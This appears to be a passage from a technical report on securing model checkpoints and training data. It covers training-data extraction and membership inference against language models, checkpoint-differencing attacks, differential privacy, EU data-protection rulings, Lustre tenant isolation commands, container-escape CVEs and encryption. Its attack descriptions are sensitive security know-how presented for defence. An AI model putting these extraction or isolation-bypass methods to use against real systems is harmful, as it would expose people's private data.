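Of the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently marked as training data, 713 were training data. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 in a practical number of attempts. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A successful membership attack is therefore weak evidence that a thief could extract the record from the model, and membership inference may still work on records that a thief cannot extract.

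Most of these experiments used 128 reference models, and few thieves could afford to train that many at the scale of a leading model. But cheaper attacks are improving. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes one that nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier methods.

### Why several checkpoints reveal more than one

Two checkpoints from the same run share most of their contents. The difference between them comes from the data the model trained on between the two saves, so an attacker can subtract one from the other to isolate that data's effect on the weights.

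Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained one model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They trained a second on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. For any phrase, they added up how much more probability the second model gave each word:

score = sum over the words of (probability in the new model − probability in the old model)

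Ordinary English scores near zero because both models predict it about equally well, while phrases from the added messages score high. In a search starting with the word "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit data. The same search with the new model alone did not return that sentence in its top 10,000 results. In other tests, the comparison recovered some planted phrases that made up only one token in a million.

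If a company honours a deletion request by retraining without one person's data but leaves the old checkpoint on disk, anyone who obtains both versions can use the same comparison to search for the removed data. This is one reason to delete old checkpoints on schedule.

The effect weakens when more training separates the two snapshots. In one experiment, a planted phrase scored 3.27 out of 5 when the second snapshot was taken directly after training on the private data. After another stage of training on public data, the score fell to 0.26. The models were small and old by current standards. In a large pre-training run, even neighbouring checkpoints are often hundreds of steps apart, so the difference between them reflects so much text that any single record probably contributes very little.

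Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, is riskier. If the starting model is public, a thief who steals one fine-tuned checkpoint has the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. The small dataset also helps the thief, because the model could easily memorize all of it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, point out that the fine-tuning data for a 2 TB model may take up less than 1 GB.

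Morris and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from the base and fine-tuned weights alone. They subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to find the direction in which training had moved the model, then searched public text for examples whose combined gradients pointed the same way. For a model that sorted news stories into four categories, they picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages and used the stolen model to label them. A new model trained on those passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data.

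This method reproduces the effect of the private data without recovering the data. On standard measures of text similarity, the chosen passages were barely closer to the originals than random passages were. A competitor could use the method to copy a commercial skill, but it would not reveal a patient's name.

In federated learning, several organizations train one model by exchanging model updates instead of their data. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) also reports from experiments that an attacker who tracks successive versions of the shared model can extract more training data than one who has only the final version.

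*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) shows that old checkpoints can also help an attacker identify training images. Its attack uses images similar to the one being tested in place of reference models, which take a lot of compute to train. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, one version of the attack identified 74.9% of the training images while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand images from outside the training set. It identified 99.0% when the attacker scored the similar images with an early checkpoint, saved before the model had memorized much.

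The researchers gave the target images wrong labels to make the model memorize them, so the percentages overstate the danger to ordinary records. They consider the method best suited to internal audits because outsiders rarely have early checkpoints, but someone who copies a whole checkpoint directory has them. Early checkpoints may help an attacker who wants the data, even if they are nearly useless as models.

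### Rebuilding records from weights or optimizer state

Some attacks on image classifiers reconstruct training images from the final weights, without running any queries. For certain networks, long training with ordinary gradient descent pushes the weights towards a state that approximately satisfies this equation:

θ = sum over training images of λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the weights, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output. The number λᵢ is zero for images that the network classifies correctly by more than the minimum margin. The attacker knows θ and adjusts a set of candidate images until the two sides of the equation match.

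*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) extended this attack to other training algorithms and tested it on networks trained with 500 images. In the main tests, the optimizer Muon gave the clearest reconstructions, plain gradient descent gave coarser ones, and images from networks trained with Adam were largely unrecognizable. This is mildly reassuring, since Adam and its variants are common in language-model training, but the paper offers no formal guarantee. The attack also does not carry over directly to text, because an attacker can shift a pixel gradually towards the right value but cannot move gradually from one word to another.

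Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much training data the optimizer state in a full checkpoint reveals. Habani and colleagues assume the attacker has the final weights and knows which optimizer produced them, but does not have the optimizer's saved statistics.

Adam's running average of the gradient could plausibly expose training data. Each step usually keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient, so the last ten steps make up about 65% of the total. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct individual records from gradients, even aggregated ones, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). With two checkpoints saved one step apart, an attacker could even calculate that step's exact gradient.

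In a large training run, each gradient averages over a huge amount of text, which probably hides any single record. A small fine-tuning job on sensitive files averages over only a few records in each step, so it hides each one much less. Until someone measures the leakage, the cautious choice is to treat optimizer state as at least as revealing as the weights.

### Which records are most exposed

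Most training records probably cannot be extracted, because models do not have room to memorize everything in a large dataset. Repetition is the clearest sign that a record is at risk. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Repeated passes over the same data also raise the risk. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes, the AUC of their membership attack rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Records seen late in training were also easier to identify than those seen earlier.

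Larger models generally memorize more, but membership inference doesn't always succeed more often against them. Its success rose with model size when Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, but not when they enlarged the dataset along with the model.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters just as much. In the test by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B revealed about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% when given 800. In the newsgroup experiment, "Israel allows freedom of religion" appeared three times, and the search ranked it first only when the attacker supplied the first four words. Such an attacker learns one word, which is harmless in most sentences but could be serious if the word is a diagnosis or a password.

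### What deduplication and differential privacy change

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that it made models emit memorized text about ten times less often and reach the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. The main drawback is the computing needed to compare every document with the rest. Deduplication is one of the few privacy measures that also improve the model, so there is little reason to skip it. But it does not protect a sensitive record that appears only once, and training for ten passes over a deduplicated dataset reintroduces some of the repetition.

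Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model. During training, the software caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. If two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any training result under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a very small number δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 2 the factor e^ε is about 7, but at ε = 111 it is more than 10^48, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

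The protection can be large in practice. On CIFAR-10, Rita and colleagues found that the strongest reference-model attack identified 97% of the target images when the model was unprotected and 12% when it was trained with differential privacy, again with one false accusation per thousand. Differential privacy also deals with a stolen checkpoint directory more completely than any other defence discussed here, because its guarantee covers every intermediate checkpoint and Adam's saved averages. The software calculates all of them from the noisy gradients.

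Training with differential privacy is slower and produces a weaker model. In experiments by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, a small model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12% at ε = 5. The planted phrase disappeared from the search results, but the model had become so poor that it mostly predicted common words. Methods have improved since then. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start at ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorization in its tests, but judged the model roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Few companies would accept that for a flagship model, though it may be acceptable for a narrow model fine-tuned on medical records.

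A team also has to check how a differential privacy guarantee defines one record. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it does not fully protect a person who appears in hundreds of sequences. For a group of k records, the bound weakens from ε to kε. Deduplication is therefore worth doing before differentially private training too.

### When weights count as personal data

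In the European Union, the theft of a model can trigger privacy duties if its weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 (Opinion 28/2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case.

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Evidence can include the choice of training data, the use of differential privacy, and tests against attacks such as membership inference and extraction.

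The board also expects regulators to treat a public model differently from one that only employees can use. A company may have judged its model anonymous because only a few trusted staff could query it, through a filtered interface, but that reasoning no longer holds once the weights are stolen. If the weights are personal data, the company normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that hasn't already run extraction tests on the model will have too little time to start them then.

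In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that a public body had passed to a consultancy after replacing the writers' names with codes. The court held that whether such data is personal for a given holder depends on whether that holder can reasonably identify the writers. But the public body could still identify them, and it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position. The judgment did not concern AI models, but by analogy, a developer that still has the training set would be unwise to argue that a thief could not identify the people in the records.

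A similar question arises in copyright law about licensed data, and courts have disagreed on the answer. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the works. Cooper and colleagues argue that under US law the answer may differ from book to book, even for the same model.

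### When a checkpoint should inherit its dataset's classification

*Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) advises life sciences teams to treat trained models and checkpoints as sensitive data derived from the originals. That is a sensible default for other fields too. A checkpoint should take the highest classification of any data used to train it, including the data used to train the model it started from. The optimizer state and every other checkpoint in the directory should take the same classification.

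A team can justify a lower classification for checkpoints in two ways. It can use differential privacy in every training stage that uses the sensitive data, with a small ε and a whole person as the unit of protection. Or it can test the checkpoints for leakage and have the data's owner sign off on the result. Testing is the weaker justification because attacks improve, so the approval should expire after a year or so. Testing is also hard to rely on after fine-tuning on a small sensitive dataset, because the model has enough capacity to memorize all of it and the base model may be public.

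For the test, the team plants invented records in the training data before the run starts, some once and others ten or a hundred times, and holds out a matching set. After the run, a tester with the weights tries to extract the planted records, allowing for small changes in wording and using whatever context a real attacker might know. The tester also tries to tell the planted records from the held-out ones. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) gives a suitable design for a series of checkpoints, in which the tester can use every version at once. If the tester recovers a record planted once, or separates the two sets clearly better than chance, the checkpoint keeps the dataset's classification.

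Protecting weights as strictly as their training data changes little for the final weights of an expensive model, which already need strong protection. It matters more for early checkpoints and small fine-tuned models, which teams tend to leave in open directories because they have little commercial value. If a hospital fine-tunes a free public model on its patients' notes, the resulting file may be worth nothing to a competitor, but it needs the same protection as the notes.

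## Separating tenants in a shared file system

Root on a client machine can bypass file permissions, so a shared file system needs a boundary that holds even when a tenant fully controls its own machines.

### Three places to draw the boundary

The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), a talk from a company that develops Lustre, compares three models.

In the node-based model, each tenant has its own group of compute nodes, and all the tenants share one file system. The storage servers check which group a node belongs to and let it access only that tenant's directory. Operators usually also separate the tenants' networks with virtual local area networks (VLANs), which divide one physical network so that machines in different parts cannot exchange traffic directly. The operator can add a tenant or change a tenant's capacity while the system runs. But the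 tenants still compete for the same drives, so one tenant's burst of checkpoints can slow another's training.

In the container model, jobs from several tenants can run on one node at the same time. A container gives a program a restricted view of the machine, but all the containers on a node normally use the same operating system kernel. Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers across many machines, uses a storage driver to attach each tenant's directory to that tenant's containers. The storage servers can identify which node sent a request, but not which tenant's container it came from. According to The Lustre Collective, the separation between tenants depends entirely on the security of Kubernetes and the containers.

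Large public clouds typically give each tenant a separate file system with its own storage and compute nodes. This isolates data and performance well, but the operator needs much more hardware and automation. Capacity is also harder to shrink. Because speed depends on capacity, a tenant with a small, busy dataset may have to pay for space it doesn't need.

| Model | What enforces the boundary | Who might cross it | Main cost |
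|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of nodes | Storage servers and the network | Someone who poses as another tenant's node | Tenants slow each other down |
| Containers on shared nodes | The node's kernel and Kubernetes | Someone who escapes from a container | A single compromised node can expose many tenants |
| Separate file systems | Separate storage and compute nodes | Someone who breaks into the operator's control software | More hardware, and capacity that is hard to adjust |

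The models differ most in what happens after a tenant gains root on a compute node. In the node-based model, a correctly configured server still lets that node access only the tenant's own directory. In the container model, a tenant with root on the node can reach every directory the node has mounted. A site that stores valuable weights should therefore avoid running different tenants' containers on one node, even though this leaves some GPUs idle.

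Containers can also share network hardware in ways that Kubernetes does not control. Fast clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data between machines without involving the operating system. Watson and colleagues explain that Kubernetes' network rules do not apply to this traffic and that, by default, containers on a node share access to the same RDMA devices. On Isambard-AI, they used modified drivers that give each isolated workload its own network number, which the switches check. That assignment depends on an identity that a program inside a container cannot change.

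### A worked example in Lustre 2.17

Lustre's nodemap feature puts clients into named groups, also called nodemaps, and applies separate rules to each. It normally recognizes a client by its network identifier (NID), an address such as 192.168.7.121@tcp. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) explains that nodemap was first built for sites whose user IDs clashed and is now Lustre's core mechanism for isolating tenants.

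In the Lustre Collective's example of a private cloud, Tenant 1 has the network 10.100.101.0/24, 300 TiB of storage and root access on its own nodes. The commands below follow that example, with corrections based on Vef and Buisson and on the Lustre manual's chapter *Mapping UIDs and GIDs with Nodemap*.

Before turning nodemap on, the operator puts the storage servers and administrative clients in a group with the properties `admin` and `trusted` set to 1, which gives them full access. Both properties should be 0 for the default group, which covers every client that matches no other group. The operator runs the `lctl` commands on the management server and all other commands on an administrative client.

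| Purpose | Command |
|---|---|
| Refuse mounts from unknown clients | `lctl nodemap_modify --name default --property deny_mount=1` |
| Create the tenant's directory | `mkdir -p /lustre/tenants/tenant1` |
| Give it to the tenant's root | `chown 100000:100000 /lustre/tenants/tenant1` |
| Count its files under one project number | `lfs project -p 100000 -s -r /lustre/tenants/tenant1` |
| Limit it to 300 TiB | `lfs setquota -p 100000 -B 300T /lustre` |
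| Create the tenant's group | `lctl nodemap_add tenant1` |
| Tie the group to its addresses | `lctl nodemap_add_range --name tenant1 --range 10.100.101.[0-255]@tcp101` |
| Expose only the tenant's directory | `lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name tenant1 --fileset /tenants/tenant1` |
| Shift its IDs into a private range | `lctl nodemap_add_offset --name tenant1 --offset 100000 --limit 100000` |
| Apply individual mapping to project numbers only | `lctl nodemap_modify --name tenant1 --property map_mode=projid` |
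| Merge the tenant's project numbers | `lctl nodemap_modify --name tenant1 --property squash_projid=0` |
| Keep local root distinct from other users | `lctl nodemap_modify --name tenant1 --property admin=1` |
| Limit what local root may do | `lctl nodemap_modify --name tenant1 --property rbac=local_admin,file_perms,quota_ops,fscrypt_admin` |
| Turn nodemap on | `lctl nodemap_activate 1` |

A fileset is the directory that a group's clients see as the root of the file system. When a tenant 1 node mounts Lustre, it sees the contents of /tenants/tenant1 and has no path to the directories beside or above that directory.

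The Lustre server adds an offset of 100,000 to each of tenant 1's user and group numbers, so user 1000 on a tenant 1 node becomes user 101000 in the file system. If tenant 2 has an offset of 200,000, its user 1000 becomes 201000. Lustre does not let two tenants' ranges overlap. The client still chooses which user number to send, so someone with root on a tenant 1 node can impersonate any user in tenant 1. But the server shifts the number into tenant 1's range, where it cannot match a user in tenant 2.

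The same shift maps the tenant's root, user 0, to user 100000, which owns the tenant's directory. The `local_admin` role lets this account keep root's capabilities after the shift. Other roles let it change permissions, set quotas and manage encryption. The list omits `chlg_ops`, which gives access to Lustre's logs of file operations, and `byfid_ops`, which lets a user operate on a file by its internal identifier instead of its path. A tenant rarely needs either, and both could help it learn about files outside its directory.

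The commands on The Lustre Collective's slides contain several errors. The quota is 300G, about a thousandth of the intended 300 TiB and too small for a single 14 TB checkpoint. A mistyped dash would probably make another command fail. The most serious error is that the commands omit the fileset shown in the diagram. According to Vef and Buisson, Lustre does not restrict a group without a fileset to any directory. A tenant set up from the slides alone could therefore mount the whole file system and read any world-readable file.

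One command meant for tenant 1 specifies tenant 2 instead. It sets `deny_unknown`, which blocks users who have no mapping. The table omits this setting because, according to the Lustre manual, it takes precedence over squashing, which replaces an unmapped number with a default one. The example uses squashing to put all the tenant's files under one project number, so an operator who wants `deny_unknown` should test the combination first.

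The manual also defines `map_mode=projid` as mapping only project numbers, but in the example the offset must also shift user and group numbers. The operator can check whether it does by creating a file as user 1000 on a tenant node and viewing it from an administrative client, where the owner should be 101000. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) avoids the question with a simpler configuration that sets `trusted` to 1, leaves `map_mode` unchanged and relies on the offset for separation.

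According to the manual, new settings take about ten seconds to reach all the servers, and until then either the old or the new rules may apply. Setting `deny_mount` stops new mounts but does not affect clients that have already mounted the file system. An operator can cut those clients off with the ban list added in Lustre 2.17, which makes the servers refuse requests from the listed addresses.

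Older versions of Lustre need a workaround to refuse unknown clients. In *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre*, Ihara sets the default group's fileset to the directory /null. If that directory does not exist, Lustre refuses the mount.

Lustre 2.17 also has dynamic nodemaps, which an operator can create for a single job and remove afterwards. Each one refines the rules of a permanent parent group, usually by narrowing them. But dynamic nodemaps exist only in the servers' memory and disappear when a server restarts or someone changes the global configuration. The job's nodes could then fall back to the parent's broader rules, so those rules must be safe on their own.

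### Why a network address is weak proof of identity

This separation depends on the server knowing which tenant a client belongs to. A network address is weak evidence because someone with root on a node can change it. If tenant 1's nodes can send traffic on tenant 2's network, and one of them takes an address belonging to tenant 2, the server may give it tenant 2's directory and range of user IDs. VLANs prevent this only if the switches enforce them and tenants cannot change the switch settings.

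According to Buisson, a site can trust client addresses if users do not have root on the clients or if the clients prove their identity cryptographically. For this proof, Lustre can use Kerberos, a widely used login system, or a shared secret key that the operator installs on the servers and the tenant's nodes.

With shared keys, the client sends a hash (a short fingerprint) of its group's name, protected by a checksum that only a holder of the key can compute. The server finds the group from the client's address, looks up the group's key and verifies the checksum. If a tenant 1 node uses a false tenant 2 address, the server refuses the connection because the node does not have tenant 2's key. Operators have to turn this on, because Lustre provides no authentication by default.

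Buisson then proposes dropping the address from this process. With a new property, `gss_identification`, the server finds the group from the hashed name instead. The group can no longer have address ranges, and any client with a valid key belongs to it. An operator can move a node between tenants by changing its key. To remove a tenant, the operator unloads the key from all the servers and deletes the group.

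In Lustre 2.17, a client can belong to only one tenant, so the servers cannot separate two tenants whose containers run on the same node. The Lustre Collective lists key-based membership among the improvements for version 2.18 or later and expects it to allow several tenants' mounts on one client. *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) also lists support for several keys on a server, which would let operators replace old keys without an interruption.

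A key is harder to fake than an address but easy to copy. If an employee leaves one in a container image, anyone who finds it and can reach the storage network may be able to join the tenant. Someone with root access on a shared node could probably also read the keys of every tenant using it. Operators should keep the VLANs and use the ban list as a second check, which Buisson's design still supports.

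*Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) describes another approach for cloud systems, called GSSIAM. The client presents an identity token when it mounts the file system, and an outside service checks it. The server then ties the session to one project number and refuses access to files with any other number, even if the request comes from local root. Lustre does not sign or encrypt later requests, to save processing time, so the design still needs a network on which an attacker cannot alter traffic or insert requests into another tenant's session. Wang expected GSSIAM to appear in Lustre 2.18.

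### How IBM Storage Scale compares

In IBM's reference design for Storage Scale, each tenant runs its own cluster of client machines, and the storage administrator authorizes that cluster by its public key. The tenant clusters do not need network connections to one another.

The operator can give each tenant either a separate file system or a fileset, which in Storage Scale is a directory tree with its own limits. Separate file systems provide stronger security and contain failures better, but each needs its own disks. Filesets share the disks, and the operator can adjust a tenant's capacity by changing its quota.

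IBM warns that access control between filesets "does not offer a hard security boundary" and that the storage administrator must fully trust the tenant's root administrator. That makes filesets a poor choice for competing customers who control their own machines. IBM recommends filesets for departments within one organization.

IBM also suggests filesets for hundreds or thousands of tenants, but in Storage Scale 6.0 the access control supports only 31 tenant clusters per file system. The safer option, a separate file system for each tenant, is limited by the maximum of 256 file systems per storage cluster. A buyer planning for many tenants should ask which limit applies to the proposed design.

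Lustre's manual makes a stronger claim than IBM's guide. It describes isolation that works even when users have root on the clients, but only if the servers can identify clients reliably and every group has a fileset. Neither document reports an independent attempt to break this isolation, so the difference in wording is weak evidence that Lustre is safer.

### Separating users who do not have root

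Nodemap does not separate researchers in the same tenant. A researcher who makes a checkpoint directory readable to everyone exposes it to all the tenant's other users. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre that runs supercomputers for many projects, has built controls to prevent this kind of mistake. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes them.

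On an ordinary Linux system, the owner of a file can open it to everyone. The laboratory modified the Linux kernel to apply a permission mask that users cannot override, so if a user tries to give everyone access to a file, the kernel removes that permission. Users also cannot share a file with a group they do not belong to. The developers contributed a change to Lustre so that it would also apply the mask, and Lustre has included that change since version 2.7.

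Users can share files only through approved project groups. Each group has a data steward, usually the project's leader, who approves members and is responsible for what the group stores. Root owns the top level of every home directory, so users cannot open their own directories to others. Support staff can temporarily relax the permission mask to publish a common dataset or model.

The laboratory also changed its scheduler so that once a user's job starts on a compute node, any spare capacity there goes only to the same user. People can log in to a node only while they have a job running on it. These rules keep one user's job from crashing another's by using up the memory, and an attacker who gains root on a node finds only one user's running programs there.

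Linux normally lets users see one another's running programs, including the commands that started them, which can contain file paths or even passwords. The laboratory hides each user's programs and jobs from other users. This restriction was already protecting users when researchers found a flaw in Slurm, the laboratory's job scheduler, that exposed information through the list of running programs (CVE-2020-27746; a CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability).

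A user-based firewall checks which user owns the program at each end of a new network connection. It allows the connection if the users match or if the connecting user belongs to the receiving program's primary group. Ordinary firewalls filter by address and port, which does not help much when researchers constantly write new programs.

Prout and colleagues list several remaining leaks. Users can still see file names in shared temporary directories such as /tmp and /dev/shm, but cannot open the files. Programs on the same node can communicate through Linux abstract sockets, which have no file and therefore no file permissions. Some programs set up RDMA connections directly through the network hardware, which bypasses the firewall.

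These controls work only if users do not have root, so the controls cannot replace nodemap for tenants who administer their own machines. The paper describes how the controls work and the laboratory's experience with them, but it reports no test in which outsiders tried to defeat them. Even so, the permission mask seems worth copying, because it prevents a common mistake without encrypting anything or slowing down reads. The kernel changes are public, although a site would have to maintain them through its own system updates.

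### How real boundaries have failed

Some failures come from errors in the storage software's own checks. CVE-2023-51786 affected Lustre 2.13, 2.14 and 2.15 before 2.15.4. According to its brief public description, incorrect access control let attackers gain privileges and obtain sensitive information. A site could therefore have been exposed even if it had set permissions correctly. Upgrading to 2.15.4 or later fixes the flaw.

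CVE-2025-12801 affected the mount service in nfs-utils, the standard Linux software for NFS. A client using NFS version 3 could ask to mount a subdirectory of a directory the server shared with it. The service looked up the subdirectory with its own high privileges and ignored the limits on the client, so the client could reach a directory that file permissions or root squash should have blocked. Linux distributions fix this through updated nfs-utils packages. Sites that don't need NFS version 3 can also turn it off.

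CVE-2025-52555, a flaw in the open-source storage system Ceph, let an ordinary user change the permissions of a directory owned by root and then read or alter its contents. The flaw affected systems that mounted Ceph through its ceph-fuse client.

Container escapes bypass the storage servers' checks. To give containers access to a node's GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs with root privileges on the node while it prepares each container. In 2024, the security company Wiz found that a malicious container image could change where a file path led after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it (CVE-2024-0132). The container could then gain access to the node's own files and take over the node.

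Attackers could bypass NVIDIA's first fix until the company issued another in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a different flaw, CVE-2025-23266. A helper program that ran as root accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make the helper load the attacker's code.

| Vulnerability | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre, CVE-2023-51786 | 2.13, 2.14, and 2.15 before 2.15.4 | 2.15.4 |
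| Linux NFS, CVE-2025-12801 | Unpatched nfs-utils serving NFS version 3 | Updated packages from each distribution |
| Ceph, CVE-2025-52555 | 17.2.7; 18.2.1 to 18.2.4; 19.0.0 to 19.2.2 | 17.2.8, 18.2.5, 19.2.3 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 (incomplete fix) | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |

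How much data a container escape exposes depends on whether tenants share a node. If they do, the attacker can read every tenant's directories mounted on that node, and the reads look like normal requests to the storage server. If the node is dedicated to one tenant, nodemap still limits the attacker to that tenant's directory. Operators should patch the toolkit quickly in either case, but single-tenant nodes also offer some protection against undiscovered flaws.

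Wiz's 2024 research on SAP AI Core, a cloud service for training and running AI models, shows the risk of relying on network restrictions alone to protect storage. The researchers began with an ordinary customer's permission to run an AI job. The service used a proxy, a program that filters network traffic, to restrict what the job could reach. But the filtering rules exempted the proxy's own user ID, and the researchers could run their job under that ID.

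Once on the internal network, the researchers found six Amazon Elastic File System shares that required no login. The shares contained customers' code and training datasets, sorted by customer number. Anyone with network access to the shares could view or change the files. Wiz reported the vulnerabilities to SAP in January 2024, and SAP had fixed them all by mid-May. Wiz said that no customer data was compromised. Because SAP runs the service, customers had no software to update.

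This is probably the clearest public example of how one tenant could reach another's training data through shared storage. The file shares accepted anyone who could connect, so the researchers did not need a flaw in the file system itself. A login requirement on the shares would have stopped them even after they had bypassed the network filter.

### Testing the boundary

A tenant should get the operator's written permission before testing, because some of the tests look like an attack. The operator then creates a second test tenant and puts a harmless marker file in its directory. Everyone should be able to read this file, because if only its owner could, the test might pass because of the file's permissions even though the fileset was missing.

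From its own nodes, the tenant can run these tests:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Mount the file system without naming a directory, then list the files | Only the tenant's own files appear |
| Check the available space with `df` | The total matches the tenant's quota, not the whole system |
| Try to mount the second tenant's directory by name | The mount fails or leads only to the tenant's own files |
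| Try to open the marker file, first as a user and then as root | Both attempts fail |
| As root, create a file under user number 101000 | The file does not belong to user 201000, who is in tenant 2 |

The last test checks the upper limit of the offset. The tenant's valid numbers run from 0 to 99,999, so 101000 is too high. If Lustre added 100,000 to it, the result would be 201000, which belongs to tenant 2. The operator has to check the file's owner from an administrative client, because a tenant node does not show the real number.

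In Ihara's demonstration, two tenants used the same mount command. Each saw only its own welcome file, and `df` showed 1 TB for one tenant and 2 TB for the other. Repeating this test after every change is a useful quick check, although it does not show whether a node could pose as one belonging to another tenant.

To test whether the network and the key check each separate the tenants, the operator gives a spare tenant 1 node an unused tenant 2 address and tries to mount the file system. The network should block the attempt. The operator then repeats the test from a port on tenant 2's network, with tenant 1's key still on the node. This time the connection should reach the storage server, which should refuse it because the key is wrong. If the server accepts it, only the network separates the two tenants.

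The operator should use `lctl nodemap_info` to confirm that nodemap is active and every tenant's group has a fileset. A client that belongs to no group should fail to mount. These checks are worth repeating after each upgrade and after a server restart, which removes dynamic nodemaps.

Two test accounts are enough to check the separation between ordinary users. One user tries to make a file readable to everyone, and the other tries to open it and to list the first user's running programs. At a site that follows the Lincoln Laboratory design, all three attempts should fail. The users can also try to exchange a message over RDMA, which is likely to work unless the site has added its own control.

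Finally, the operator compares the installed software with the fixed versions in the table above and with the suppliers' current security notices. Sites that use Ceph should also check for CVE-2025-30156, and sites that use AIStore, NVIDIA's storage software for AI data, should check for CVE-2026-24270. The operator should check the version on every node, because an attacker who can choose where a job runs needs only one unpatched node.

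## Encrypting stored files and controlling the keys

Nodemap and the other boundaries between tenants rely on storage servers that hold every file in readable form (plaintext). Anyone who controls those servers, or pulls a drive out of one, can bypass the boundaries. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. How much it helps depends mainly on where the file is encrypted, because the file is in plaintext everywhere between that point and the program that uses it.

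### Four places to encrypt

A self-encrypting drive uses its own hardware to encrypt data. Alternatively, software on the storage server can encrypt data before writing it to ordinary drives, or the file-system client can encrypt it on the compute node before it crosses the network. The training program can also encrypt its own checkpoints, so the file system receives them already encrypted.

The table shows who can still see plaintext in each case.

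| Where encryption happens | Thief of a drive | Storage operator | Root on the client | Co-tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | No, once the drive loses power | Yes | Yes, for any file the server lets that client read | Yes, if permissions and tenant separation fail |
| Storage server | No, unless the key is on the drive too | Yes | Yes, as above | Yes, as above |
| File-system client | No | No, unless the operator also controls the client | Yes, while the key is loaded | Only on the same node, if permissions fail |
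| Application | No | No, unless the operator also controls the client | Yes, by reading the program's memory | No, unless the co-tenant obtains the key or root |

In *IBM Storage Scale*, Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues (2024) compare self-encrypting drives with encryption on the client. The drives have almost no measurable effect on speed and encrypt everything stored on them, including file names. But the server sends the data over the network unencrypted, so drive encryption protects against little beyond lost, stolen or discarded drives.

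When a supplier says that its storage is "encrypted at rest", a tenant should ask which machine holds the key. NIST's control SC-28 requires an organization to protect stored information, and its enhancement SC-28(1) requires cryptography. Both are in the moderate baseline. Guo and colleagues' 2025 draft of the HPC overlay adds a discussion to SC-28 and leaves SC-28(1) unchanged. The organization chooses which information and components the control covers, so an auditor could accept self-encrypting drives even though every storage administrator can still read the weights.

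With application encryption, the training program encrypts a checkpoint, which then stays encrypted wherever anyone copies it. The other three methods in the table decrypt a file whenever an authorized program reads it, so an ordinary copy to an object store arrives in plaintext unless something encrypts it again. However, application encryption requires the team to maintain the encryption code, and every tool that opens a checkpoint has to support it.

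### How Lustre encrypts on the client

Lustre uses fscrypt, the Linux kernel's library for encrypting files. Buisson's 2020 documentation for *lustre* explains the process:

1. Someone sets an encryption policy on an empty directory. All ordinary files and directories created inside it inherit the policy.
2. The user loads a master key into the client's kernel. For the recommended cipher, AES-256-XTS, this is 64 random bytes.
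3. When a program creates a file, the client generates a random 16-byte number, called a nonce, and stores it with the file's metadata. The client then calculates a separate key for that file: file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, nonce).
4. The client encrypts the contents in blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes. It mixes in each block's position, so two identical blocks in a file look different once encrypted.
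5. The servers store the encrypted blocks exactly as they arrive. When a program reads the file, the client fetches the blocks and decrypts them.

HKDF is a one-way function, so someone who steals one file's key cannot compute the master key from it. The servers never receive either key, so an attacker who can read all of a storage server's memory still cannot read the files. Ceph uses the same library in the same way, and its servers do not have the keys either.

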